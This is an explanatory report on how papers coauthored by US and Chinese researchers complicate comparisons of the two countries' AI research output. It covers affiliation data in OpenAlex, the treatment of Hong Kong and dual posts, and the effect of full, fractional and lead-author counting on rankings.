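# How US-China coauthored papers complicate comparisons of the two countries' AI research

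## How much AI research the two countries write together

Comparisons of American and Chinese research in artificial intelligence (AI) are usually based on counts of papers and citations. The two countries compete for first place in most such rankings, but their researchers also write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. A joint paper, meaning one with at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, belongs on both sides of the comparison, so analysts have to decide how to credit it. How much that decision matters depends on how many joint papers there are and whether they are more common among the papers used in rankings as evidence of quality.

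### Papers and citations as a measure of research

Published papers are convenient evidence because each one gives its date, its authors' names and stated affiliations, and the earlier papers it cites. Bibliographic databases catalogue this information, so analysts can sort papers by field, year and country. Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database, held more than 70 million records by early 2019.

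Paper counts measure quantity, so analysts use citations to assess quality, reasoning that researchers cite work they find useful. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2025), a statistical series from the body that governs the US National Science Foundation, treats widely cited papers as an indicator of research quality. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more heavily than others, so a fair comparison ranks each paper against others from the same field and year. A highly cited paper is one above a stated threshold in that ranking, often the top 10 percent.

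Counts of papers leave out much AI work, especially work that companies do not publish. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns in its guidance on research metrics that publication is less common in areas where militaries or companies dominate, as companies now do in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to a university. Yet only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 came from companies alone, down from 17 in 2021. The omission may not affect the two countries equally, since the same survey credits 50 of the 2025 models to the United States and 30 to China.

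Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses CSET data, which include only publications with an English title or abstract and lack many Chinese journals, so China's total is too small. US-Chinese teams have good reason to publish in English, so these gaps probably exclude few joint papers and make joint work look like a larger share of Chinese research than it is.

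Most of the figures below come from full counting, which US statistical agencies call whole counting. Each country with an author on a paper gets credit for one whole paper. In Stanford HAI's example, a paper with two authors at US institutions and one at a Chinese institution adds one to the US count and one to the Chinese count. A paper with nine US authors and one Chinese author would also add one to each. CSET uses this rule because an outsider cannot observe how much each coauthor contributed.

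When a coauthored paper counts as one full paper for each country, country totals add up to more than the number of papers. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, the United States has 46 and China 41, and the totals for the ten leading countries and territories add up to 155. Fractional counting avoids this by dividing a single credit for each paper among the countries.

### The size of the overlap

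The count spanning the most years is in the National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023), which covers AI articles in Scopus from 2003 to 2022, in journals and conference proceedings. China has 274,096 articles and the United States has 133,601. The report uses full counting, so the 13,631 articles the two countries wrote together appear in both totals. No other pair of countries wrote as many together. The highest-ranked pair that includes neither country is the United Kingdom and Germany, in eleventh place with 2,166 articles.

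The same 13,631 articles weigh differently on the two sides:

- 13,631 / 274,096 ≈ 5.0 percent of China's articles
- 13,631 / 133,601 ≈ 10.2 percent of US articles

Joint articles make up twice as large a share of the US total as of the Chinese total because the US total is about half the size. The two countries produced 394,066 articles between them, counting each article once, and 3.5 percent of these were joint. That overlap is too small to change which country publishes more. If every joint article were counted only for the United States, China would still have 260,465 articles to 133,601.

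Two very large producers would write many papers together even if they had no special preference for each other. To allow for this, the National Science Board also calculated an index of collaboration:

$$IC_{xy} = \frac{C_{xy}/C_x}{C_y/C_w}$$

Here $C_{xy}$ is the number of papers that countries x and y wrote together, $C_x$ and $C_y$ are each country's international coauthorships, and $C_w$ is the world total of international coauthorships. The numerator is the share of x's international coauthorships that involve y, and the denominator is y's share of the world total. A value of 1 means that x works with y about as often as y's share would predict. The highest values are for small neighbouring countries, with Slovakia and Czechia at 30.42 and Serbia and Hungary at 15.79. The board also notes that the US-China overlap is large in most subjects, not just AI.

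China can top the list of pairs without its researchers collaborating abroad unusually often, because it publishes so many AI papers. Using the same Scopus data, Boothby and Schneider (2024), in *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, found that 37 percent of US AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had a coauthor in another country, compared with 17 percent of Chinese ones.

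The distinction helps explain why Elsevier's own 2018 report on AI research can seem to contradict the board's ranking. Elsevier analysed more than 600,000 publications from 1998 to 2017, according to TechNode's *China's AI research has grown its global impact but lags US, Europe* (2019). Its analysts trained a classifier to separate AI papers from others, as an Elsevier executive explained in the presentation *Artificial Intelligence* (de Kleijn-Lloyd, 2019). China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 9 percent in 1998–2002 to 24 percent in 2013–17, while the US share fell from 25 to 17 percent.

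Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest of the report for a US national security commission, records that the share of papers with international coauthors doubled over the twenty years in China, the United States and Europe. Higher shares went together with more citations relative to the average. The digest gives no count of US-China papers. Elsevier also concluded from patterns of mobility and collaboration that China worked in relative isolation, and Information Age's *China on verge of becoming global leader in AI research* repeated this finding. The conclusion is about rates, so China and the United States could still have written more papers together than any other two countries.

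Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), using data from CSET, gives a much larger number of joint papers, with 9,660 in 2021 alone. That was about five times the 2010 level but somewhat below the 2020 level. CSET counted each pair of countries once per paper, so a paper with four US and four Chinese authors counts as one collaboration. The United Kingdom and China came next with 3,560 papers, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom with 3,340. (The report's chart assigns the 3,560 papers to the UK and China, but an article on the institute's website, Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), assigns them to the US and the UK.) The 2026 edition of the report breaks AI publications down by country, sector and topic but has no count of joint papers.

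For later years, there is a ranking of collaborators but no count of joint papers. Digital Science, the company that owns the Dimensions database, published an analysis of AI research from 2000 to 2024 by its chief executive, Daniel Hook. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), the company's announcement of the analysis, reports that China is the leading AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and depends less on collaboration with them than they do on collaboration with China. That fits the difference in rates that Boothby and Schneider found. Without a count of joint papers, readers can't tell from the announcement whether the overlap has grown or shrunk. The announcement also serves to advertise the company's data.

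It may seem odd that one source has 9,660 joint papers in a single year and another has 13,631 in twenty. The explanation probably lies in what each of them accepts as an AI paper. Estimates of the field's size vary severalfold:

| Source | Database | Year | AI publications worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Kleijn-Lloyd | Scopus, with a trained classifier | 2017 | over 60,000 |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | CSET's merged database, English only | 2021 | 334,497 |
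| Boothby and Schneider | Scopus, by subject class of the journal | 2022 | 123,402 |
| Ellis | Dimensions | 2024 | 60,000 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | OpenAlex, computer science only | 2024 | about 258,000 |

The National Science Board identifies AI papers mainly by the subject class of the journal or proceedings, so it can easily miss an AI paper in a medical journal. CSET uses a classifier to identify each publication that develops or applies AI. CSET also counts preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Company laboratories often announce results this way, but the board excludes preprints. The count of joint papers and the national total it is divided by should therefore always come from the same source.

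### The overlap among highly cited papers

The overlap is larger among highly cited papers. The main evidence comes from CSET, which found that in 2021 joint papers were 28 percent of the highly cited AI papers with a US affiliation and about 17 percent of those with a Chinese one. CSET selected AI papers with its classifier, kept those in the top 10 percent by citations, and applied full counting. Its database merges and deduplicates six sources: Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, the preprint server arXiv, Papers With Code, and China National Knowledge Infrastructure. CSET's *Counting AI Research* describes the last, a catalogue of Chinese-language work, as a deliberate addition to a set that was otherwise mostly in English.

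Both percentages describe the same set of joint papers, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the national totals. If 28 percent of the US total equals 17 percent of the Chinese total, then China had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States that year (0.28 / 0.17). Roughly 12 percent of all highly cited papers from either country were joint.

These figures can't be compared with the National Science Board's 10 and 5 percent to show that joint work is about three times as common at the top. The board's figures cover only peer-reviewed articles, over two decades that include early years with little joint work. CSET's cover a much wider range of publications from one recent year.

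The 2022 AI Index allows a rough check using only CSET's data for 2021. Its regional shares of journal articles, conference papers and preprints imply about 56,000 US publications, and it puts China's output 63.2 percent higher, or about 91,000. The 9,660 joint papers would then be about 17 percent of US output and 11 percent of Chinese output. On that estimate, joint papers are about 1.6 times as common among each country's highly cited AI papers as among all its AI papers. The estimate is loose because the preprint share used for the United States includes Canada and the Index covers only publications in English. Still, much of the apparent jump from 10 to 28 percent seems to come from comparing different years and databases.

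An earlier brief, CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, used a stricter threshold, the top 5 percent. Chinese output by that standard rose from half the US level in 2010 to parity in 2019. The brief adds that joint papers accounted for "24 percent of both countries' highly cited AI publications" in 2019, which could mean 24 percent of each country's papers or 24 percent of the two sets combined.

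The brief's figure of 24 percent for 2019 is much more likely to be the joint share of each country's papers than of the two countries' combined papers. The brief reports that the two countries had equal totals that year, so a single percentage could describe both. If 24 percent were the share of the combined papers, about 39 percent of each country's papers would be joint. For example, if each country had 100 papers and 39 were joint, there would be 161 different papers, and 39 is about 24 percent of 161. A share of 39 percent would also look oddly high next to the 28 and 17 percent for 2021. The figures for 2019 and 2021 do not make a trend, because the brief identified AI research by grouping papers that cite one another, while the later analysis used the classifier.

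The larger share of joint papers near the top is consistent with what CSET found for science as a whole. Between 2010 and 2022, 33 percent of China's papers with foreign coauthors reached the top 10 percent by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. For AI in particular, a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports* has its finding as its title: *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Collaboration may improve the work, but stronger researchers may also find foreign partners more easily, and a paper with authors in two countries may draw citations from two professional networks. The difference in citation rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

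Selecting papers by conference gives a different result from selecting them by citations. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* examined the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, and found that 141, or 2.7 percent, had authors at both US and Chinese institutions. In CSET's data for 2021, joint papers were 2.9 percent of English-language AI publications worldwide. The years and methods differ, and joint work may have declined in between, but the NeurIPS count does not suggest that joint papers are especially common there.

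## Deciding which country an author belongs to

Before anyone can count joint papers, a database has to assign every author to a country. Papers usually name the author's university, company or institute, often with an address, and software works out the country from that. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gets these country assignments from OpenAlex, a free bibliographic database from the nonprofit OurResearch.

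### From affiliation to country

OpenAlex gathers affiliations as plain text from sources such as publishers' records, PDFs and online repositories. According to its help page *Raw affiliation strings*, OpenAlex's software finds about 18 candidates for each piece of text in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research institutions, then scores them and picks one, several or none. The country comes from the registry's entry for the chosen institution. If no institution matches but the address names a country, the software uses that country, according to OpenAlex's *How do you assign papers to specific countries*.

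Stanford HAI uses the resulting list of countries for each author. Some affiliations come from the author's most recent publications rather than the paper itself. Stanford HAI then applies full counting.

In a random sample, the version of the matching software in use since 28 September 2026 identified exactly the right institutions for 89 percent of affiliation texts, up from 73 percent for the previous version. The 2026 Index came out in April, before this improvement, so repeating its count today will probably give somewhat different totals.

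These mistakes should distort countries' totals less than universities' totals. If the software confuses two institutes in Beijing, the paper is still counted for China. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found OpenAlex's affiliations less precise than Scopus's, but it mainly warns about counts for individual institutions.

### Papers with no known country

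Missing affiliations are a bigger problem. In 2024, 39.3 percent of the AI publications in Stanford HAI's data had no known country. China's share was 17.8 percent and the US share was 7.3 percent, slightly below India's. These shares look low because the unknown papers are part of the total. Leaving them out gives:

- China: 17.76 / (100 − 39.25) ≈ 29 percent
- United States: 7.29 / (100 − 39.25) ≈ 12 percent

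(The published shares add up to exactly 100 percent, although shares of papers should add up to more under full counting. They are probably shares of all the credits, not of all the papers.)

This calculation assumes that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. It raises both shares by the same factor, so China still has about 2.4 times the US share. To match China's total, the United States would need to lead by about 27 percentage points among the unknown papers, whereas China leads by 17 points among papers with a known country. The two groups seem unlikely to differ that much, so China almost certainly published more, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

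Whether a paper has a country in OpenAlex depends partly on its publisher. American and Chinese researchers may not use the same publishers equally, so the papers without a country may have a different mix of American and Chinese work from the rest. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined more than 13 million journal articles in all fields, mostly from large commercial publishers. In OpenAlex's September 2025 data, 95 percent of the articles from 2023 had an institution, but coverage then dropped to 61 percent. Elsevier and Springer Nature don't pass affiliations to Crossref, the registry from which OpenAlex takes much of its data. Coverage seems to have worsened with a new version of OpenAlex in November 2025, which had institutions for only 6.3 percent of Elsevier's articles from 2025.

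Other evidence, none of it specific to AI, suggests that Chinese papers are more likely to be missing from country counts. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, cite earlier research in which missing data led to a particularly large undercount of Chinese institutions. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It identified a country for 56 percent of all OpenAlex papers, but for 95 percent of those on the shortest citation paths from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to patents. If papers close to American research are easier to assign to a country, the published figures understate China's lead.

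Comparisons between years are riskier. The US share of AI publications fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, when the share of credits with no known country jumped. If about 14 percent of credits had no country in 2023, the US share of the rest would have been 12 percent in both years, and missing data would explain the whole decline. Jahn advises users of a dashboard built on the same database not to rely on its data from 2024 onward.

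Older OpenAlex data also label many Chinese-language papers as English. Zheng and colleagues found this when they investigated why China's output of English-language papers in OpenAlex seemed to catch up with that of the United States in 2011 and then collapse by 2016, while Scopus and Web of Science showed steady growth. The cause was China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which supplied 60 to 70 percent of OpenAlex's Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. Zheng and colleagues checked a sample of the CNKI papers labelled as English by hand and found that 99 percent were in Chinese. Stanford HAI's series begins in 2013, so its first few years may overstate China's share and make its later growth look too slow. OpenAlex had also recorded only the first author of some CNKI papers, which would make a joint paper look purely Chinese.

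### Hong Kong and the boundary of China

Even with complete data, an analyst has to decide what counts as China. OpenAlex uses the country codes of the International Organization for Standardization, as OpenAlex's *Countries* explains, and Hong Kong has its own code. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately in its count of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, with 46 for the United States, 41 for China and 15 for Hong Kong.

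Combining China and Hong Kong could put China first, but the two numbers can't simply be added. A paper with authors in both Beijing and Hong Kong is already in both totals, and it should count only once for the combined territory:

$$\text{combined total} = 41 + 15 - \text{papers with authors in both}$$

Counting Hong Kong as part of China would give a total between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers had coauthors in both Hong Kong and mainland China. China would lead with fewer than ten such papers, tie the United States at 46 with exactly ten, and stay second with more. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the Japanese bank, charts the same list with Hong Kong included in China and shows China ahead by 56 to 46. That is correct only if none of Hong Kong's 15 papers had a coauthor in mainland China, which is hard to believe given how closely their universities work together.

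The appendix to the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), doesn't give the overlap or a rule for Hong Kong. It links to a list of the 100 papers, which an analyst could use to count the overlap.

Whether to count Hong Kong's papers as China's is a new question, because adding them could not have changed which country came first from 2021 to 2023. The United States led China by at least 16 papers then, and no third country or territory had more than ten.

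Counting Hong Kong as part of China or separately is defensible, as long as the analyst does so consistently. Including it changes which papers count as international collaborations. A paper by researchers at Stanford and the University of Hong Kong becomes a US-China paper, while one by researchers in Shenzhen and Hong Kong is no longer international. Analysts who add Hong Kong to China's total but use a count of US-China papers that excludes it will underestimate the overlap between the two countries' research.

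### Authors with posts in both countries

A paper with only one author can still count as a US-China joint paper. If a professor holds posts at a US and a Chinese university and lists both on a paper, OpenAlex records both countries.

Many authors are affiliated with more than one institution. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2019) examined 22 million Scopus articles by authors in 40 countries. The share of authors naming more than one institution rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 16 percent in 2019, when almost one in three articles had at least one such author. About a quarter of multiple affiliations were international, most often involving the United States, China, Germany or the United Kingdom. This suggests that roughly 4 percent of authors had affiliations in two countries.

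The increase was stronger in high-impact journals, so second posts may account for some of the extra joint work among highly cited papers. The study can't show how much, because it covers all fields and every pair of countries. The number of such posts also changes over time. Using Web of Science data for 2017 to 2021, Tong and Yang (2023) found in *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* that papers led by authors with posts in several countries declined after 2020, and that China's had been falling since 2018. In AI, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) report in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that a growing number of NeurIPS authors have two affiliations, but many of these authors are affiliated with a university and a company, which may be in the same country.

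Some second posts are real jobs with a laboratory and students, while others may be little more than a title. Universities have a reason to offer such titles, since every paper that carries their name helps them in rankings. Hottenrott and colleagues cite a study of highly cited researchers in which Saudi Arabia ranked high among countries once secondary affiliations were counted.

An analyst could assign each author to a single country by treating the first institution the author lists as the main one. This removes papers that count as joint only because one author has posts in both countries, but it also ignores real work at the second institution and depends on the order in which the author lists them. A better check is to count joint papers in the usual way, then count only those with at least one author based solely in the US and another based solely in China. OpenAlex lists each author's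 affiliations, so both counts are possible, and the difference between them would show how much of the overlap depends on people with posts in both countries.

### Company laboratories abroad

Companies cause a similar problem even when each author holds only one post. Microsoft has its headquarters near Seattle and a large research laboratory in Beijing, Microsoft Research Asia. A paper from the Beijing laboratory can be counted as Chinese because the laboratory is in China, or as American because Microsoft owns it.

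The 2026 AI Index seems to use both rules. For the 100 most-cited papers, Stanford HAI checked the affiliations and assigned countries by the location of an organisation's headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count for the United States. Its figures for all AI publications come from OpenAlex, which would count the same paper for China if its software matched the affiliation to the laboratory's own registry entry, but for the United States if it matched the parent company's. OpenAlex also lets users combine a laboratory's papers with those of its parent.

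Microsoft contributed to five of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, and the United States led China by 46 papers to 41. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many of Microsoft's five came from Beijing. If three came entirely from Beijing and had no other institution on them, counting by location would move them from the US total to the Chinese one and put China ahead by 44 to 43. If a paper also had a coauthor at a Chinese university, China would already have credit for it, and only the US total would change. Counting by location would also credit the United States with papers from the US laboratories of Chinese companies, so it would not necessarily favour China overall.

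Location is the better rule for studying where researchers work and which country's universities and labour market they draw on. Ownership is better for studying who controls the results, since a company can use its Beijing laboratory's work in products it develops in the United States. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, mixes the two rules. It defines US institutions by headquarters in one chart and places researchers by physical location in another. A Microsoft researcher in Beijing would belong to a US institution in the first chart and be in China in the second.

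### Place of work and place of training

All of these rules assign a paper to a country by where its authors work. Many researchers at US institutions grew up and studied in China, and their papers count as American. A paper by a Chinese graduate student and an American professor at the same US university doesn't count as a US-China paper.

MacroPolo sampled 675 authors of papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and used the country of an author's first degree as a rough measure of origin. The two ways of assigning countries gave opposite leaders:

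| Authors in the 2019 sample | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| By place of work | 59% | 11% |
| By country of first degree | 20% | 29% |

The United States led because it attracted researchers from abroad, and 56 percent of authors with a first degree from China were at US institutions. By the 2022 conference, US institutions had 42 percent of authors and Chinese institutions had 28 percent, while nearly half of the authors in the sample were of Chinese origin.

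Most of these researchers have stayed in the United States, which supports assigning credit by place of work. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, six were still doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were about evenly divided between companies and professorships.

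These numbers also suggest that inferring an author's country from recent papers usually gives the right answer for this group, because few of its members moved in any one year. But "US institution" may again mean one headquartered in the United States, in which case someone who moved to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as having stayed. The study also follows only people who had reached the United States by 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best young researchers now stay in China from the start.

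The argument for assigning authors to the country where they work is that employers and funders there pay the salaries and provide the computers, and that affiliations are available for most papers. This method shows which country's institutions are producing research now, but not how much that research depends on people trained elsewhere. MacroPolo estimated that if every researcher of Chinese origin left for China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top AI researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. Place of training is more useful for questions about visas or about how well each country educates future researchers.

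Counts of joint papers miss some of the connections between US and Chinese research. In *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, Xie and Freeman (2023) used 2018 Scopus data on all sciences to estimate that China-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27 percent of US papers, and that researchers who had returned to China after working in the United States contributed to 38 percent of Chinese papers. Each group contributed to far more papers than researchers in the two countries wrote together.

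Place of training is harder to measure because someone has to look up each author's education, and studies usually cover a few hundred people from one conference. It also isn't always clear which training should count. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned to China, earned a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI in 2023. Yang's papers from Carnegie Mellon count as American by place of work and by doctorate, but as Chinese by first degree.

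## Dividing the credit for a joint paper

After assigning each author to a country, an analyst still has to decide how much credit each country gets for a joint paper. There are three main alternatives to full counting. Fractional counting usually divides the credit in proportion to the number of authors in each country. Lead-author counting gives all the credit to the country where the first author works. The third option is to leave joint papers out of the comparison.

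OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, uses fractional counting by author. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the site's data and repeats its example of a paper with four authors at US institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. The table shows how each rule would credit that paper if the first author is the one in China.

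| Rule | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by author | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Fractional counting in equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lead-author counting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving joint papers out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, because the analyst needs only a list of countries for each paper. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue against them using the example of a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Equal shares give each organisation half, while counting by author gives 0.9 and 0.1. The author list doesn't show which split is closer to the truth, but nine authors will usually have done more of the work than one. If an author has posts in two countries, Waltman and van Eck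 divide that author's share between the two countries. Hung warns that OpenAlex may not record such authors consistently, so the division can depend on how they were recorded.

Lead-author counting assumes that the first author usually contributed most, but that assumption makes no sense in fields that list authors alphabetically. Some analysts instead use the corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper. The first and corresponding authors can be in different countries. In Waltman and van Eck's example, one country gets full credit for a paper when it is counted by first author, and another gets full credit when it is counted by corresponding author.

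### The dispute over the right rule

CSET uses full counting because outsiders can't see what each coauthor contributed. That is also an argument against dividing the credit equally among authors. Waltman and van Eck answer that full counting also treats all coauthors as equal. They add that fractional counting may be badly wrong about a single paper, but the errors should mostly cancel out over a country's whole output.

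That holds only if the errors are random. If American researchers usually did more of the work on joint papers than their Chinese coauthors, or less, the errors would all be in the same direction and add up.

The main objection to full counting, that it counts joint papers twice, matters most for averages, because these papers tend to collect more citations than others. Waltman and van Eck imagine a world with two countries and four papers. Country A writes two papers alone, which receive 3 and 6 citations. Country B writes one alone, which receives 1, and the two countries write one together, which receives 10. The average paper has 5 citations. With full counting, the countries' averages are:

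$$A: \frac{3 + 6 + 10}{3} \approx 6.3 \qquad B: \frac{1 + 10}{2} = 5.5$$

Both countries are above the world average, although there are no others to be below it. If each country gets half of the joint paper, the result makes more sense:

$$A: \frac{3 + 6 + 0.5 \times 10}{2.5} = 5.6 \qquad B: \frac{1 + 0.5 \times 10}{1.5} = 4$$

Waltman and van Eck are mainly concerned with comparisons between fields. Full counting raises averages most in fields where coauthorship is common and brings extra citations, so it favours countries that specialise in those fields. A full-count comparison of two countries within AI largely avoids this problem, but it still counts their joint papers twice. The problem could also return if the two countries specialise in different branches of AI.

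One drawback of fractional counting, according to Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2014) in *The European Union, China, and the United States*, is that a country can score worse simply because its researchers work more with foreigners. Waltman and van Eck instead think that fractional counting is neutral and that full counting gives collaborators an unfair advantage, so anyone who values collaboration should measure it separately.

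The disagreement is partly about what the count is for. In *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022) defend full counting as a measure of participation and of access to knowledge. A Chinese researcher who is one of ten authors on a paper from Stanford knows how the work was done, and full counting reflects China's access to that knowledge. Waltman and van Eck accept this reading but think a country's contribution is usually more useful to know. They have the stronger case when the question is which country produces more or better AI research, because a country shouldn't get as much credit for one minor coauthor as for a paper written entirely by its own researchers.

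Official US statistics use both rules. *S&E publications, by selected country* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), divides the credit when counting total output. NCSES's *S&E publications in the top 1% most-cited journal articles* (2026) uses full counting. Dividing a full count of top papers by a fractional count of all papers would give a rate that is too high, especially for countries that collaborate a lot.

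### What the rule can change between two countries

CSET's figures for 2021 show how much the division of credit matters in AI. Joint papers made up 28 percent of highly cited US papers (the top 10 percent by citations) and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese ones. If there were 100 joint papers, the United States would have 100 / 0.28 ≈ 357 highly cited papers and China 100 / 0.17 ≈ 588, with the joint papers included in both totals. Without them, the United States would have 257 and China 488.

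| Treatment of the 100 joint papers | United States | China | China's lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 357 | 588 | 231 | 1.65 |
| Half to each country | 307 | 538 | 231 | 1.75 |
| Left out | 257 | 488 | 231 | 1.90 |
| All to the United States | 357 | 488 | 131 | 1.37 |
| All to China | 257 | 588 | 331 | 2.29 |

China leads in every row, and in the top three rows it leads by the same number of papers. The ratio differs among those rows because subtracting the same number from two unequal totals increases the ratio of the larger to the smaller. Two articles could therefore report ratios of 1.9 and 1.65 from the same data.

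A short formula covers all the ways of dividing the credit. Let *u* and *c* be the numbers of US and Chinese papers that are not joint, *j* the number of joint papers, and *s* the average US share of the credit for them. If only these two countries exist, the US total is *u* + *sj* and the Chinese total is *c* + (1 − *s*)*j*. Subtracting the US total from the Chinese one gives:

$$\text{China's lead} = (c - u) + j(1 - 2s)$$

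With equal splitting, *s* is one half and the last term is zero. The term is also zero when the analyst leaves joint papers out. Full counting adds *j* to both countries' totals, so the gap between them doesn't change. All three rules therefore always put the same country ahead.

Counting by author or by lead author can change which country leads, because *s* can then be anything from 0 to 1. But the last term can never be larger than *j*, so if one country leads by more than the number of joint papers, no division of those papers can put the other country first. In the example, China leads by 231 papers and only 100 are joint, so it stays first however they are divided.

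A small lead can depend on how credit for joint papers is divided. Under full counting, the United States leads China by 46 to 41 among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Six joint papers, all with a first author in China, would be enough for lead-author counting to reverse the order, giving the United States 40 and China 41. CSET's earlier brief found the two countries exactly level in the top 5 percent of AI papers in 2019, and in a tie any uneven split of the joint papers puts one country ahead.

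The formula also shows how much a systematic error in fractional counting would change the lead. If joint papers had equal numbers of American and Chinese authors but the Americans did 60 percent of the work, the true lead in the example would be 211 papers instead of 231.

### Coauthors in other countries

Many papers have coauthors in Britain, Canada, Singapore or elsewhere, and fractional counting gives those countries a share too. Let *a* be the credit that the United States loses to third countries on its *u* papers, and *b* the credit that China loses on its *c* papers. Leaving aside joint papers that also have authors in a third country, the formula becomes:

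$$\text{China's lead} = (c - u) + j(1 - 2s) + (a - b)$$

Splitting the credit for internationally coauthored papers reduces the US total by a larger percentage than China's. Boothby and Schneider found that 39 percent of US AI papers in 2022 had a foreign coauthor, compared with 16 percent of Chinese ones. Under full counting, the United States had 12,642 AI papers that year and China had 42,524, or 3.4 times as many. If half the credit for each internationally coauthored paper went to other countries, the totals would fall to about 10,200 and 39,100, and China would have 3.8 times as many.

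When the two countries' totals are closer, credit lost to third countries can decide which ranks first. The Nature Index, which tracks articles in selected science journals, publishes both kinds of count. According to the South China Morning Post's *China was the biggest contributor to research in top science journals*, almost 25,200 articles in 2022 had at least one author in the United States and around 23,500 had one in China. Counted by share of authors, China led with nearly 19,400 to the United States' 17,610. The United States kept about 70 percent of the credit for its articles and China about 83 percent. Articles with equal numbers of American and Chinese authors cannot explain that difference, because they take the same amount of credit from both countries.

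The same reversal occurred among the most-cited papers in all fields. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) examined the top 1 percent by citations for 2018 to 2020 and divided the credit for each paper among countries according to how many of its institutions were in each. China received 27.2 percent of the credit and the United States 24.9 percent. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, put these shares at 4,744 and 4,330 papers in its *Fact of the Week* (2022). News coverage focused on China's lead, but the United States was still slightly ahead when NISTEP gave full credit to every country on a paper, according to an extract from *Science* on Library Learning Space (2022).

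However, full counting doesn't always put the United States first. Wagner and colleagues used it on papers from 2019 and found 8,422 Chinese papers in the top 1 percent and 7,959 American ones. They ranked papers from all fields in a single list instead of comparing each paper with others in its field. This method favours fields with high citation rates, and they think it largely explains why their results differ from earlier US and European reports that showed China behind.

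Wagner and colleagues also compare counting rules and find that fractional counting lowers the US figure more than the Chinese one. This is weak evidence on its own, because their fractional figures come from an older dataset that, unlike the one behind their other figures, adjusts for field, and the two datasets share only two years. Waltman and van Eck made a cleaner comparison by applying several rules to the same set of 2009 and 2010 papers from all fields. Dividing the credit for each paper among the addresses on it reduced the US total by 16 percent and China's by 12 percent. For Switzerland, which collaborates far more, the drop was 42 percent.

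Switching to fractional counting can make the United States look worse on the number of papers but better on average citations. The US average fell only from 1.34 to 1.30 times the world level, while China's fell from 0.95 to 0.88. The United States rose from eighth to fourth among the 25 largest producers on this measure, because most of the countries that had been ahead of it depended more on highly cited international papers.

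Waltman and van Eck found much smaller differences among the alternatives to full counting. For each of the 25 countries, counting by author, by address and by organisation gave totals within 1.5 percent of one another. The largest gap between any two alternatives was 6 percent, between equal country shares and first-author counting for Scotland. These results suggest that the choice among the alternatives matters little for large totals across science. But a single AI conference has far fewer papers, and most of its joint papers could easily have first authors from the same country.

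### Comparisons in AI

China's lead in the total number of AI papers is too large to be reversed by how credit for joint papers is divided. Using fractional counting, Hung puts China at 35.9 percent of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States at 12.0 percent, though these figures are provisional because OpenAlex adds some papers late. In 2024 China had 33.1 percent, and Hung's growth rates imply about 11.2 percent for the United States, so China had almost three times the US share. The 2026 AI Index, which uses full counting, gives China 2.4 times the US share for 2024.

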